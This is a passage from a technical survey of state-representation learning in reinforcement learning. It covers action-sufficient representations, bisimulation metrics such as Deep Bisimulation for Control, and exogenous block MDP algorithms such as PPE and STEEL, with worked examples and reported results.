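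The masks are parameters of a sequential variational autoencoder and train together with its networks. Let $s^A$ be the variables currently selected for the ASR, $s^N$ the others, and $C_t=(a_{t-1},a_t,s^A_{t-1})$. Training maximises

$$L_{\text{rec}}+L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_3\big[I(s^A_t;R_{t+1}\mid C_t)-I(s^N_t;R_{t+1}\mid C_t)\big]-\lambda_1\mathrm{KL}-\lambda_2\|m\|_1-\lambda_4\|m-\hat m\|_1-\sum_k\lambda_k\|D_k\|_1.$$

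The first two terms train the model to reconstruct the current image and the next reward, and to predict both one step further ahead. The bracketed expression is the contrast that IFactor uses for reward relevance. The KL term works as it does in IFactor but covers only the ASR.

The remaining terms concern the graph. The mask $m$ marks the selected variables, while $\hat m$ marks those whose learned arrows lead to the reward. Penalising their difference pushes the statistical selection to agree with the graph. The other penalties use $\|\cdot\|_1$, the sum of absolute values, to push mask entries towards zero, which leaves few variables and few arrows.

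Huang and colleagues compute each mutual information as a difference between two entropies, for example

$$I(s^A_t;R_{t+1}\mid C_t)=H(s^A_t\mid C_t)-H(s^A_t\mid R_{t+1},C_t).$$

One network predicts the variables from $C_t$, and another predicts them from both $C_t$ and the return. If adding the return makes the prediction sharper, the variables carry information about the return.

The penalties can exclude variables that the definition includes. Suppose a variable carries $i$ nats of information about the return that no other variable supplies. Moving it from $s^N$ to $s^A$ raises the bracketed term by $2i$ and the sparsity penalty by $\lambda_2$. Ignoring the KL term, the move improves the objective only if $i>\lambda_2/(2\lambda_3)$, so a variable with a weak or rare effect on the return may stay in $s^N$.

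When the recorded actions are random, training can use a simpler objective, which is to find variables that help predict the action when the return is known. For example, a driver might toss a coin to decide whether to go or stop at traffic lights. The driver's choices are independent of the colour, but among the crossings with a high return, going coincides with green. The action and the colour both affect the return, so they become dependent once we condition on it.

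Huang and colleagues prove only for linear systems that data determine the model up to a rotation of the latent variables. For images, the evidence that the method works is experimental.

### CarRacing and VizDoom

In the game CarRacing, the agent earns 1,000/N points for each tile it visits on a track of N tiles, and loses 0.1 points per frame. Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 drives with random actions and trained a model with 32 latent variables, 21 of which were in the action-sufficient representation (ASR). The learned masks were sparse. Few variables affected the reward, few responded to the action, and most depended on their own previous value.

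Policies that used the 21 variables outperformed those based on Dreamer, DBC (a bisimulation method described below) and two other latent-state methods, SLAC and PlaNet. Huang and colleagues also compared their method with Ha and Schmidhuber's world model, using the same evolutionary search to train both controllers. The best average score over 1,024 drives was 65 points higher with the ASR. They then added natural videos to the background and measured returns after 2,000 training episodes:

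| Method | Return ± standard error |
|---|---|
| Dreamer | 621 ± 124.5 |
| DBC | 803 ± 112.5 |
| ASR, policy trained on recorded experience | 938 ± 87.2 |
| ASR, policy also trained inside the model | 954 ± 98.6 |

The first ASR policy's lead over Dreamer is about twice the standard error of the difference. Its lead over DBC is slightly less than one standard error, so this experiment, with five random seeds, does not establish whether that policy or DBC is better.

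An autoencoder without the ASR terms did much worse, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that those terms are pivotal. However, they limited this autoencoder and the other latent-state methods to 21 latent variables in total, while the ASR model used 32 to reconstruct images and passed 21 of them to the policy. Some of the ASR model's advantage may come from the 11 additional variables, which could store visual detail that the policy did not need.

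In VizDoom's "take cover" scenario, the agent moves left or right and earns one point for every time step it survives. A deep Q-network, a standard learner for discrete actions, survived about 400 steps longer on average with the ASR than a recurrent version that worked directly on the images. In both games, training inside the learned model sped up learning.

### Merging states that behave alike

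ASRs keep or drop whole variables, while bisimulation can also ignore differences between values of the same variable. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the exact conditions. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $\tilde s$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$r(s,a)=r(\tilde s,a),\qquad \sum_{u\in G}P(u\mid s,a)=\sum_{u\in G}P(u\mid \tilde s,a).$$

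Putting every state in its own group satisfies these conditions but simplifies nothing, so the useful grouping is the coarsest one, which merges as many states as the conditions allow. If a single image is not enough to determine the state, one can group histories of observations and actions instead, as *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) does.

Exact groups are brittle, because even a tiny difference in reward splits two states. A bisimulation metric measures how differently two states behave:

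$$d(s,\tilde s)=\max_a\Big\{(1-c)\,|r(s,a)-r(\tilde s,a)|+c\,W_1(d)\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid\tilde s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

with $c$ between 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the least cost of turning one probability distribution into another, when moving probability $p$ from state $u$ to state $v$ costs $p\,d(u,v)$. The metric appears on both sides of the equation. Starting from zero distances and applying the right-hand side repeatedly leads to the only solution.

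Suppose state A gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and state B gives 0 forever. Their distance satisfies $d=(1-c)+c\,d$, so $d=1$. If states X and Y give no reward but X leads to A and Y leads to B, then X and Y are a distance $c$ apart. If X leads to A only 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise to B, the distance is $0.7c$. Each further step of delay multiplies the distance by $c$ again.

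### Deep Bisimulation for Control

The maximum over actions is hard to compute when actions are continuous, such as forces on a robot's joints. The on-policy version averages over the actions that a policy $\pi$ takes:

$$d_\pi(s,\tilde s)=|r^\pi_s-r^\pi_{\tilde s}|+\gamma W_1(d_\pi)(P^\pi_s,P^\pi_{\tilde s}).$$

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an encoder whose distances approximate this metric. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), pairs recorded time steps at random. For a pair with encodings $z_i$ and $z_j$, the encoder minimises

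$$\Big(\|z_i-z_j\|_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2.$$

Here $\hat P$ is a learned Gaussian model of the next encoding, and the bars mark encodings that training treats as constants. DBC uses $W_2$, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, because it has a simple formula for Gaussians. Training alternates between the encoder, the dynamics model and a Soft Actor-Critic policy. DBC has no decoder, so its training doesn't favor a large background over a small target. It did better than reconstruction-based methods when natural videos filled the background.

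Averaging over the current policy can merge states that require different actions. Suppose an agent enters one of two equally likely rooms, each with two levers, and pulling either lever ends the visit. The left lever gives a reward of 1 in the first room and 0 in the second, and the right lever does the reverse. A policy that pulls levers at random gets an average reward of ½ in both rooms, so $d_\pi=0$. If the encoder merges the rooms, the policy has to act the same way in both and can never average more than ½. Taking the maximum over actions instead keeps the rooms apart, because the left lever's reward differs between them. DBC has some protection against merging such states, because the network that estimates returns also trains the encoder.

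### Why bisimulation can be coarser

Zhang and colleagues claim that bisimulation groups correspond to the causal ancestors of the reward, which are the variables with a directed path to it and therefore the ASR. Half of this is easy to prove. Let $u$ be the ASR and $v$ all the other variables. No arrow leads from $v$ to the reward or to the next $u$, since otherwise some of $v$ would belong to the ASR. Hence

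$$r(u,v,a)=r(u,a),\qquad \sum_{v'}P(u',v'\mid u,v,a)=P(u'\mid u,a).$$

If we group states with the same $u$, any two states in a group have, under every action, the same reward and the same probability of reaching each group. Grouping by the ASR, which ignores the other variables, is therefore always a bisimulation. The coarsest bisimulation merges all the states that this grouping merges, and may merge more.

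It can also merge more. Take a track with three positions, $x=-1$, $0$ and $1$, where the agent earns 1 at each step it spends at the centre. It can stay where it is or move. Moving from either end leads to the centre, and moving from the centre leads to one of the ends at random. The two ends are mirror images. They pay the same, staying keeps the agent in the group of ends, and moving takes it to the centre. Bisimulation merges them and keeps two groups. The ASR has to keep $x$, with all three values, because $x$ affects the reward. (A track with only the two ends would not show the difference. If both paid the same under every action, $x$ would not affect the reward and the ASR would drop it too.)

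The definition compares the same action in both states. If the actions were "left" and "right", going left would lead to the centre from only one end, so bisimulation would treat the two ends as different states. Merging them would require a broader abstraction that can also relabel the actions.

If we replace $x$ in the track example with two variables, the distance from the centre and the side, the reward depends only on the distance. The ASR then drops the side and agrees with bisimulation. An ASR therefore depends on which latent variables the model learns, while exact bisimulation groups do not.

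The mirror track is also a counterexample to part of Zhang and colleagues' theory. They conclude that a bisimulation representation carries over to any new reward with the same causal ancestors or a subset of them. A reward for standing at the left end still depends only on $x$, but an agent that cannot tell the ends apart cannot learn to collect it reliably. The old groups remain valid only if the new reward is also the same for all states within each group.

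Changing the reward can also make whole variables unnecessary. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) trained a bisimulation encoder with a reward that depended on two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. When the reward depended only on $x$, the learned representation was much less sensitive to $y$. An ASR would also drop $y$ if $y$ did not influence $x$.

### When there is no reward to compare

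Efroni, Misra and colleagues point out in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2022) that bisimulation merges all states into one if the reward is the same everywhere. In a task with rare rewards, the representation therefore doesn't help the agent explore until the agent finds its first reward.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, derive a bound that makes the problem precise. Let $c_R$ and $c_T$ be the weights of the reward and transition terms, $\Delta$ the largest difference in average reward under the current policy, and $D$ the largest distance between any two states. The Wasserstein distance cannot exceed $D$, so

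$$D\le c_R\Delta+c_TD,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D\le\frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,\Delta.$$

If the policy never earns a reward, $\Delta=0$ and every distance is zero, even if other actions would earn one. A collapsed encoder then gives the policy the same input everywhere, which makes it harder to find the reward that would separate the states again. DBC's convergence proof avoids this case by assuming that the policy keeps improving.

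Without rewards, ASR would also tend to select no variables, because its mutual-information terms vanish, as IFactor's do, and only the penalties remain. But its autoencoder still has to reconstruct the images, so the information stays in the full latent state, and training can select variables from it once rewards appear.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also describe the opposite failure, in which distances between encodings can grow without limit. If the dynamics model predicts encodings that are further apart than the current ones, the target distances grow and the encoder spreads out to match them. They prevent this by confining encodings and predictions to a ball whose diameter is the bound with $\Delta$ replaced by the full range of possible rewards. To counter collapse, they add an inverse model on the encodings and an intrinsic reward for transitions that the dynamics model predicts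 badly.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested these changes on a cartpole task that gave a reward only when the pole was within 1 per cent of the usual range of angles. DBC failed even without distractors. Soft Actor-Critic, which has no metric, solved the clean task but failed once they added random numbers to the state. The version with bounded encodings and intrinsic rewards solved the task with and without this noise. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, every method without intrinsic rewards scored near zero. DBC with intrinsic rewards but no bound was unstable and also failed. The improved method also learned a sparse-reward cartpole task from images with video backgrounds, on which DBC made no progress. They acknowledge that they had to set the weights of the intrinsic reward and inverse model by trial and error.

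### Later remedies

In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a method called TEB, which replaces the reward difference with the difference between two random draws from a learned reward predictor. The predictor outputs a Gaussian whose standard deviation has a fixed minimum, so two draws almost always differ, even where every true reward is zero. If each draw has variance $\Sigma$, the average absolute difference is $2\sqrt{\Sigma/\pi}$, and they prove that the expected largest distance is positive and at most $c_R/(1-c_T)$ times this average.

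A positive distance is not enough to make the representation useful. If the predictor's mean and variance are the same everywhere, every pair of images gets the same target distance, even two images of the same state. The noise then separates images with different backgrounds as much as images with different robot positions. TEB also trains its predictor on sums of rewards over several steps, which spreads a rare reward over the steps before it. This may account for more of the benefit than the noise does.

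TEB worked well in practice. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards, it succeeded 87.9 per cent of the time at pulling an object with a stick and 98.4 per cent at pushing one back, higher than all the compared methods. Without the exploration bonus, the metric still worked better with predicted rewards than with true ones on most of the three tasks tested, but that comparison does not separate the effects of the noise and the longer time span. The bonus rewards the agent for moving away from the average latent state, without changing the optimal policy. In two square mazes, TEB visited 87 and 85 per cent of the area, against 71 and 66 per cent for the best existing method, but in a maze with a bottleneck the two were nearly equal (47 and 46 per cent). The mazes supplied the true coordinates, so they tested the bonus but not the encoder.

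Other variants rely less on reward. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) builds a bisimulation-like metric from the agent's control over future states. Such a metric can work without reward, but it would keep the adjustable green light in the cartpole scene. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) compares only how states evolve under the policy. Without the reward-difference term, a distance of zero between all states satisfies the recursion exactly, so another part of the training has to keep the latent states apart.

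Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, combine a bisimulation loss with a second training task inside DreamerV3. They hide random blocks of the video and train the model to match the features of the complete video. This provides a training signal even when all rewards are equal, but they added it because, they argue, bisimulation with an imperfect dynamics model may capture the task without removing everything else.

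### How much the metric contributes

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compared five metric-learning methods, including DBC, across 370 combinations of task and noise. They prove that the exact metric assigns zero distance to two observations that differ only in noise, provided the noise evolves independently and does not affect the reward. The on-policy metric also does this if the policy ignores the noise. If the policy acts differently when the background changes, the same robot position can lead to different rewards under different backgrounds. The metric then assigns a nonzero distance to images that differ only in background, and the encoder learns to keep the background.

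Luo and colleagues measured both returns and how well each encoder filtered out noise. The metric loss had only a marginal benefit when they trained encoders with it alone. SimSR, the best method on tasks with noisy state vectors, owed much of its success to predicting its next latent state and normalising its features. DeepMDP, which predicts rewards and next latent states but has no metric loss, was a strong competitor.

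## Exogenous block MDPs and learning with guarantees

Proofs about bisimulation and action-sufficient representations describe what an ideal state description contains, but not how much experience an agent needs to learn one. For some environments, researchers can prove that the amount of experience needed depends on the size of the endogenous state, which actions can change, and not on the size of the exogenous state, which evolves by itself.

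### Removing the exogenous part of the reward

An early version of the idea removes part of the reward but leaves the state unchanged. In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) wanted to tune a mobile-phone network. The operator can set the signal strength at which phones switch to another frequency band, but the share of users with slow connections depends heavily on how many people are using the network. An agent therefore needs many trials to average out this variation and see the effect of its own setting.

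Let $s$ be the endogenous state and $\xi$ the exogenous state. Dietterich and colleagues assume that

$$P(s',\xi'\mid s,\xi,a)=P(s'\mid s,\xi,a)\,P(\xi'\mid\xi),\qquad r=r_{\text{end}}(s,\xi,a)+r_{\text{exo}}(\xi).$$

This is looser than the condition for dropping a variable in a Denoised MDP, because $\xi$ may influence both $s$ and $r_{\text{end}}$. For example, $\xi$ can include a traffic light, with the gain or loss from driving on counted in $r_{\text{end}}$. As in a Denoised MDP, an agent that learns from $r_{\text{end}}$ alone finds an optimal policy, but here it may need to observe $\xi$ to do so.

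The benefit depends on variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, $\mathrm{Var}(B)/(\delta\epsilon^2)$ trials are enough to estimate the expected value of a return $B$ to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$. Suppose the endogenous return has variance 1, the exogenous return has variance 9, and the two are independent. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is 400 trials for the full return and 40 for the endogenous one. In general, removing the exogenous part lowers the bound when

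$$\mathrm{Var}(B_{\text{exo}})>-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(B_{\text{exo}},B_{\text{end}}).$$

The condition fails when the two returns tend to cancel, because the full return is then steadier than the endogenous one.

If nobody has labelled the exogenous variables, the agent has to find them. Dietterich and colleagues search for linear combinations of the observed variables whose next values, given their present values, don't depend on the action or the other variables. They measure this dependence with partial correlations. A linear regression then predicts the reward from the exogenous variables, and the agent learns from the reward left after subtracting this prediction. A poor regression does little harm, because subtracting any function of the exogenous variables leaves the best policy unchanged. Labelling a controllable variable as exogenous is a more serious error, because the regression could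 then subtract reward that the agent earned through its actions.

In a simulator built from five days of data on 105 network cells, Dietterich and colleagues found that agents learning from the endogenous reward converged in 165 steps. By then, the agent learning from the full reward had achieved 73 per cent of their improvement, and it needed another 90 steps to catch up. They also built a small system that violates the variance condition. As predicted, an agent given the true endogenous reward learned more slowly in this system than one given the full reward. But the agents that used the discovered variables matched the full-reward agent, because the search had found exogenous combinations the researchers had not known about.

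Two of the three researchers later proved that such algorithms find the correct subspaces when the observation is a linear mixture of the two states. A camera image is not a linear mixture of positions and lighting, so images require a different model.

### The exogenous block MDP

In *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, Efroni and colleagues describe an agent walking beside a pond in a park. Its position on the path is the endogenous state. The ducks, the ripples and the changing sunlight make up a far larger exogenous state. The exogenous block MDP, or EX-BMDP, formalises this situation with two assumptions. The two parts start independently and evolve independently,

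$$\mu(s,\xi)=\mu(s)\,\mu(\xi),\qquad T(s',\xi'\mid s,\xi,a)=T(s'\mid s,a)\,T(\xi'\mid\xi),$$

and no image can arise from two different latent states. The second is the block assumption. It guarantees that a function $\phi$ exists that maps every image to its endogenous state, and another that maps it to its exogenous state, although the agent knows neither. The endogenous state takes one of $S$ values, while the number of exogenous states can be arbitrarily large.

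These assumptions exclude several cases from earlier sections. Wind that moves a boat cannot be exogenous and has to go into $s$, just as it had to go into $x$ in the simpler Denoised MDP. A person who walks in front of the camera violates the block assumption, and so does a joint whose speed cannot be seen in a single frame. Bodies with many joints also fit the model badly, because six joints with ten positions each give a million endogenous states, before counting their speeds. A traffic light is allowed, because the reward may depend on the whole image.

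Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, point out that one EX-BMDP can have several valid factorisations into endogenous state $s$ and exogenous state, and they look for the one with the fewest endogenous states. For instance, a lamp that switches on and off on a fixed schedule could go in either part, but putting it in $s$ would double the number of endogenous states.

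### Why earlier guarantees break down

Earlier algorithms for block MDPs did not divide the latent state into $s$ and $\xi$, and the amount of data they needed grew polynomially with the number of latent states. In the park, each combination of walker position and duck arrangement is a separate latent state for these algorithms, so 20 positions and 1,000 arrangements give 20,000 latent states.

The HOMER algorithm trains a model to distinguish real transitions from invented ones. Efroni and colleagues show that if an agent walks along a path near some ducks, HOMER can treat two identical steps as different because the ducks moved differently, so it may create a separate state for every arrangement of the ducks. One-step inverse models can instead merge positions that the agent needs to distinguish. Bisimulation merges all states until the agent finds a reward.

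A more general obstacle concerns Bellman rank, a standard measure of how hard a problem is to learn. It is defined using a table with a row for each policy that could gather data and a column for each candidate value function. Each entry is the candidate's average error in the Bellman equation on that policy's data. The table's rank is the number of linearly independent rows, which in an ordinary block MDP cannot exceed the number of latent states. But a policy can react to the ducks, for example by turning left only when one is near the bank. Each such rule produces its own joint distribution of walker and ducks, and Efroni and colleagues prove that the number of independent rows can therefore grow with the number of exogenous states.

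The growth does not mean that the environment is hard to explore. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies another measure, coverability, to EX-BMDPs. Coverability asks how well a single distribution of data can cover everything that any policy might reach. Whatever the policy $\pi$ does, it cannot change the ducks, so

$$P_h(s,\xi,a\mid\pi)\le P_h(\xi)$$

at every time step $h$. Take data in which the ducks follow their usual distribution and the $S$ positions and $A$ actions are equally likely. A combination then has probability $P_h(\xi)/(SA)$, which is at most $SA$ times smaller than under any policy. With 20 positions and four actions the factor is 80, however many ducks there are.

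### Predictive Path Elimination

Efroni and colleagues use this in an algorithm called Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), which aims to find a policy cover. This is a small set of policies that includes, for each latent state, one that reaches it with the highest possible probability. An $\alpha$-policy cover may fall short of that probability by up to $\alpha$. In an EX-BMDP, a set of policies that covers every endogenous state without reacting to the exogenous state also covers every combination of endogenous and exogenous states, so the cover needs at most $S$ policies per time step.

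PPE uses the simplest policies of this kind, which are fixed sequences of actions, or paths. At each time step it

1. extends every path it has kept by each possible action,
2. follows randomly chosen paths from this list and records the image at the end of each,
3. trains a classifier to guess the path from the image,
4. deletes one of any two paths that the classifier cannot tell apart.

An agent that moves left or right twice along a line can take four paths: LL, LR, RL and RR. LR and RL both end where the agent started, so an ideal classifier given an image from there assigns each a probability of ½. PPE deletes one of them and keeps three paths, one for each possible final position. After ten moves there are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible positions, so PPE keeps 11 paths.

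The ducks don't help the classifier, because they behave in the same way whichever path the agent follows. For a path $v$ and an image $o$ that shows the states $s$ and $\xi$,

$$P(o\mid v)=q(o\mid s,\xi)\,P(s\mid v)\,P(\xi).$$

The first and last factors are the same for all paths. When Bayes' rule turns this expression into a guess about the path, they cancel:

$$P(v\mid o)=\frac{P(s\mid v)}{\sum_{v'}P(s\mid v')}.$$

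The best guess therefore depends only on $s$. This would not hold if the agent chose its actions by looking at the ducks, because their positions would then contain information about the path.

PPE decides which paths to delete by averaging the absolute difference between the probabilities the classifier gives to two paths. With $n$ candidate paths, deterministic transitions and a perfect classifier, this average is 0 if the two paths end in the same state and $2/n$ otherwise. PPE deletes a path when the measured average is at most $5/(8n)$, which allows for classifier errors.

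The method needs nearly deterministic endogenous transitions, since otherwise one path would lead to several states. The proof allows a total deviation of $1/(4SH)$ from deterministic transitions, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For $S=20$ and $H=10$, an action may lead to the wrong state at most once in 1,600 attempts. The agent must also begin each episode in nearly the same endogenous state.

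### How much data PPE needs

With probability at least $1-\delta$, PPE finds a cover after a number of episodes of order

$$(SA)^2\,H\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal F|\,SAH}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of classifiers that the agent considers. With $S=20$, $A=4$ and $H=10$, the leading term $(SA)^2H$ is 64,000. If the 1,000 arrangements of the ducks counted as part of the state, $S$ would be 20,000 and the same formula would give $6.4\times10^{10}$.

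PPE's prescribed sample size also includes a factor of 16 and the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class. Efroni and colleagues assume that the class contains the ideal classifier for every possible set of paths, which could require up to $A^{S(H+1)}$ members. The logarithm of that number is about 305 in this example, so the guarantee could require hundreds of millions of episodes. The exogenous state can also affect the sample size indirectly, because a more complicated background may need a richer class of classifiers.

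PPE learns without rewards, so an agent can reuse its results for later tasks. The classifier provides an encoder, and the record of deleted paths provides a table of transitions. If a new reward depends only on $s$, the agent can plan with this table. If the reward also depends on $\xi$, as with a traffic light, the agent can use the policy cover to train a policy on the images. In both cases, the additional data needed grows with the size of the endogenous state space, not the exogenous one.

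### The combination lock and the grid world

Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a combination lock with ten actions. At the first step, one action starts a route to the full reward, another starts a route to a reward of 0.1, and the other eight lead to permanent failure. At each later step, one action keeps the agent on its route and the other nine lead to failure. Random action sequences almost never open a lock with 40 steps. The observation mixes the state with noise and with $H$ binary distractors, each of which flips with probability 0.1 at every step.

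PPE solved the lock at lengths of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards, did not solve even the five-step lock within 500,000 episodes. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar observations, it solved the lock at 5 and 10 steps but not at 20 or 40. HOMER, an algorithm with a one-step inverse model, and a bisimulation agent failed at every length. A separate test on a two-step lock helps explain why HOMER failed. HOMER's encoder distinguished the states well without distractors, but its accuracy fell sharply with 100 distractors, while PPE's stayed high.

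The lock suits PPE because the lock's transitions are deterministic and its reward gives almost no guidance. A second test used images of a seven-by-seven grid with five coloured ellipses drifting over it. After 200,000 episodes per time step, PPE no longer merged any paths that led to different states, an error that could prevent it from exploring part of the grid. After 500,000, it still kept 56 redundant pairs of paths out of roughly 200,000, which wastes data but doesn't prevent exploration. The agent planned with the learned transitions and obtained the optimal return. The episode counts are large for a grid with at most 196 combinations of position and direction.

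### Random transitions with separate variables

Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, allow random endogenous transitions but give up images. The agent observes $d$ separate variables with $S$ possible values each, and its actions can affect at most $k$ of them. It doesn't know which ones. Their algorithm, ExoRL, finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best after a number of episodes of order

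$$\mathrm{poly}(S^k,A,H,\log d)\,\Big(\frac1{\epsilon^2}+\frac1{p^2}\Big),$$

where $p$ is a lower limit on how reliably some policy can reach each endogenous state that is reachable at all. A panel with 100 on-off indicators has about $1.3\times10^{30}$ states. If the agent controls three of them, $S^k$ is only 8, and the other 97 enter through $\log 100\approx4.6$.

An action may affect a variable only in a state that the agent has not yet learned to reach, so the agent cannot first test each variable for control and then explore with those that pass. Proving that a variable is exogenous can also take an impractical amount of data, since the action might have a tiny effect on it. OSSR, the first stage of ExoRL, avoids the need for this proof by selecting, at every time step, a set of variables that are certainly endogenous and sufficient for near-optimal exploration. It can leave out a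 weakly controlled variable if exploration works almost as well without it. The second stage uses the resulting policies to maximise reward.

ExoRL needs an upper limit on $k$ and a value for $p$ in advance. It also assumes that exogenous variables have no effect on reward, so unlike PPE, it cannot use an exogenous variable such as a traffic light.

### A single run without resets

A robot in a real room cannot easily return to the same starting position thousands of times. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) removes the need for resets with an algorithm called STEEL, which repeats a fixed sequence of actions. With deterministic transitions and finitely many endogenous states, the agent must eventually enter a cycle that revisits the same endogenous states. STEEL chooses each sequence so that it is certain to include a transition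 the agent has not yet recorded, and continues until it has learned them all.

STEEL finds the length of a cycle by trying candidate lengths from the longest down. For each candidate, it makes two sets of images. If the candidate is right, the first set contains only images of one endogenous state and the second contains none of that state, so a classifier can separate them. If the candidate is too long, both sets contain images of the same state and the classifier should fail.

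That test works only if the background cannot reveal which set an image came from. In two images taken moments apart, the ducks are in nearly the same places. STEEL therefore waits between the samples it compares for at least the mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$, after which the exogenous state has largely forgotten where it began. The total number of steps is of order

$$ND|\mathcal S|^2A+|\mathcal S|At_{\text{mix}}+\frac{|\mathcal S|^2D+|\mathcal S|t_{\text{mix}}}{\epsilon},$$

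apart from logarithmic factors. Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of endogenous states, $N$ an upper limit on it, $D$ the longest distance between two states, and $\epsilon$ the encoder's permitted error rate. For 20 states, four actions, $N=20$ and $D=19$, the first term is 608,000 steps.

STEEL requires endogenous transitions to be exactly deterministic and every state to be reachable from every other. The user must supply upper bounds on the number of states, the distances between them and the mixing time. Slow changes such as the seasons make the mixing time very long, and a video that repeats in a fixed loop never mixes. But STEEL does not require the image to reveal the exogenous state, so it allows the agent to switch off a television whose programme continues unseen. PPE's assumptions rule this case out.

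Levine and colleagues tested STEEL on locks with 20, 30 and 40 states and on a display of nine mazes, only one of which showed the agent's own movements. STEEL recovered the states and transitions perfectly in all 160 runs. Varying only the noise did not change the number of steps. The locks took about 1.9, 4.3 and 7.9 million steps and the mazes 41 million. Methods that predict past actions had solved the same mazes in roughly 1,000 to 10,000 steps, but without a guarantee on the amount of data. Identifying the state from an observation was also easy, because for each state one element of the observation was 1 exactly when the agent was in that state.

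*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relaxes a different assumption. Its algorithm, SimGolf, can handle random endogenous transitions, but Levine and colleagues point out that the agent must be able to reset the environment to any observation it has already seen. This is possible in a simulator but not in a real park, where the agent cannot return the ducks to their earlier positions.

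| Algorithm | Observations | Endogenous transitions | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | images | nearly deterministic | nearly the same state each episode |
| ExoRL | separate variables | may be random | random state each episode |
| STEEL | images | deterministic | none |
| SimGolf | images | may be random | any earlier observation |

### Exogenous states that the agent has to predict

In stock control, the exogenous state is often the only thing worth learning about. A shop cannot control demand, but the best order depends on it. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies whether an agent needs to experiment when all the randomness comes from an exogenous process such as demand. In the shop's case, current stock, the order and demand together determine the next stock level. If the shop records demand and knows how stock responds,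 it can calculate afterwards what any other order would have earned, so it may have little need to experiment.

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) considers systems in which the exogenous variables account for most of the randomness. It bounds the regret, which is the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy. Only the size of the exogenous state space appears in the leading terms of the bound, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a lower bound of order $Hr\sqrt K$ for $K$ episodes, where $r$ is the effective dimension of the exogenous state. The average loss per episode therefore falls no faster than $1/\sqrt K$.

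PPE's bound depends on the endogenous state, while these bounds depend on the exogenous state. They do not conflict, because they apply to different problems. PPE never learns how the ducks move because they don't affect the agent's position, but a shop has to take demand into account to order well.

### Recorded data

All four algorithms in the table choose their own actions. Learning from recordings is harder, and Misra and colleagues' lower bound shows that it can take exponentially more data when the recordings don't include the actions.

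Recordings that include the actions can mislead too. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) object that methods based on exogenous block MDPs, including extensions to single trajectories and action-free data, select variables from observational trajectories, so a distractor that varies with the controllable state can look controllable. The objection does not apply to PPE as Efroni and colleagues run it, because PPE draws its paths at random and does not change them in response to the ducks. It would apply if someone trained the same classifier on recordings of a walker who turned back whenever the ducks came close. The ducks would then help predict the path, so training would push the encoder to record them.

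## Learning state by predicting past actions

PPE predicts the agent's path from its final image, so every path has to start in nearly the same state. An inverse model doesn't have this requirement, because it receives both an earlier and a later image and predicts the action that followed the earlier one. Training an encoder this way requires recorded actions, but not rewards or image reconstruction.

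### Why the background drops out

Suppose a robot arm moves at random in front of a television. In the first image, $o$, the arm has endogenous state $s$ and the television exogenous state $\xi$. In the second, $o'$, taken $k$ steps later, they have states $s'$ and $\xi'$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the first action was $a$:

$$P(a\mid o,o',k)=\frac{q(o'\mid s',\xi')\,P(\xi'\mid\xi,k)\,P(s'\mid s,a,k)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b}q(o'\mid s',\xi')\,P(\xi'\mid\xi,k)\,P(s'\mid s,b,k)\,\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

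The factors $q(o'\mid s',\xi')$ and $P(\xi'\mid\xi,k)$ are the same for every action, so they cancel, as the factor for the ducks does in PPE. The best prediction depends only on $s$, $s'$ and $k$, so an encoder can drop the television without making the predictions worse.

The cancellation requires that the policy $\pi$ not depend on the television. It also does not determine how much of the arm's own state the encoder has to keep.

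### What a one-step model can merge

*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with six positions in a ring. The agent can step forwards or backwards, and we also let it stand still. An encoder could give opposite positions the same code, with A for positions 1 and 4, B for 2 and 5, and C for 3 and 6. A forward step changes A to B, B to C or C to A, a backward step does the reverse, and standing still leaves the code unchanged. Two successive codes always determine the action, so a one-step inverse model makes no errors. But an agent at position 1 that used these codes to plan a route to position 4 could not tell that it wasn't already there.

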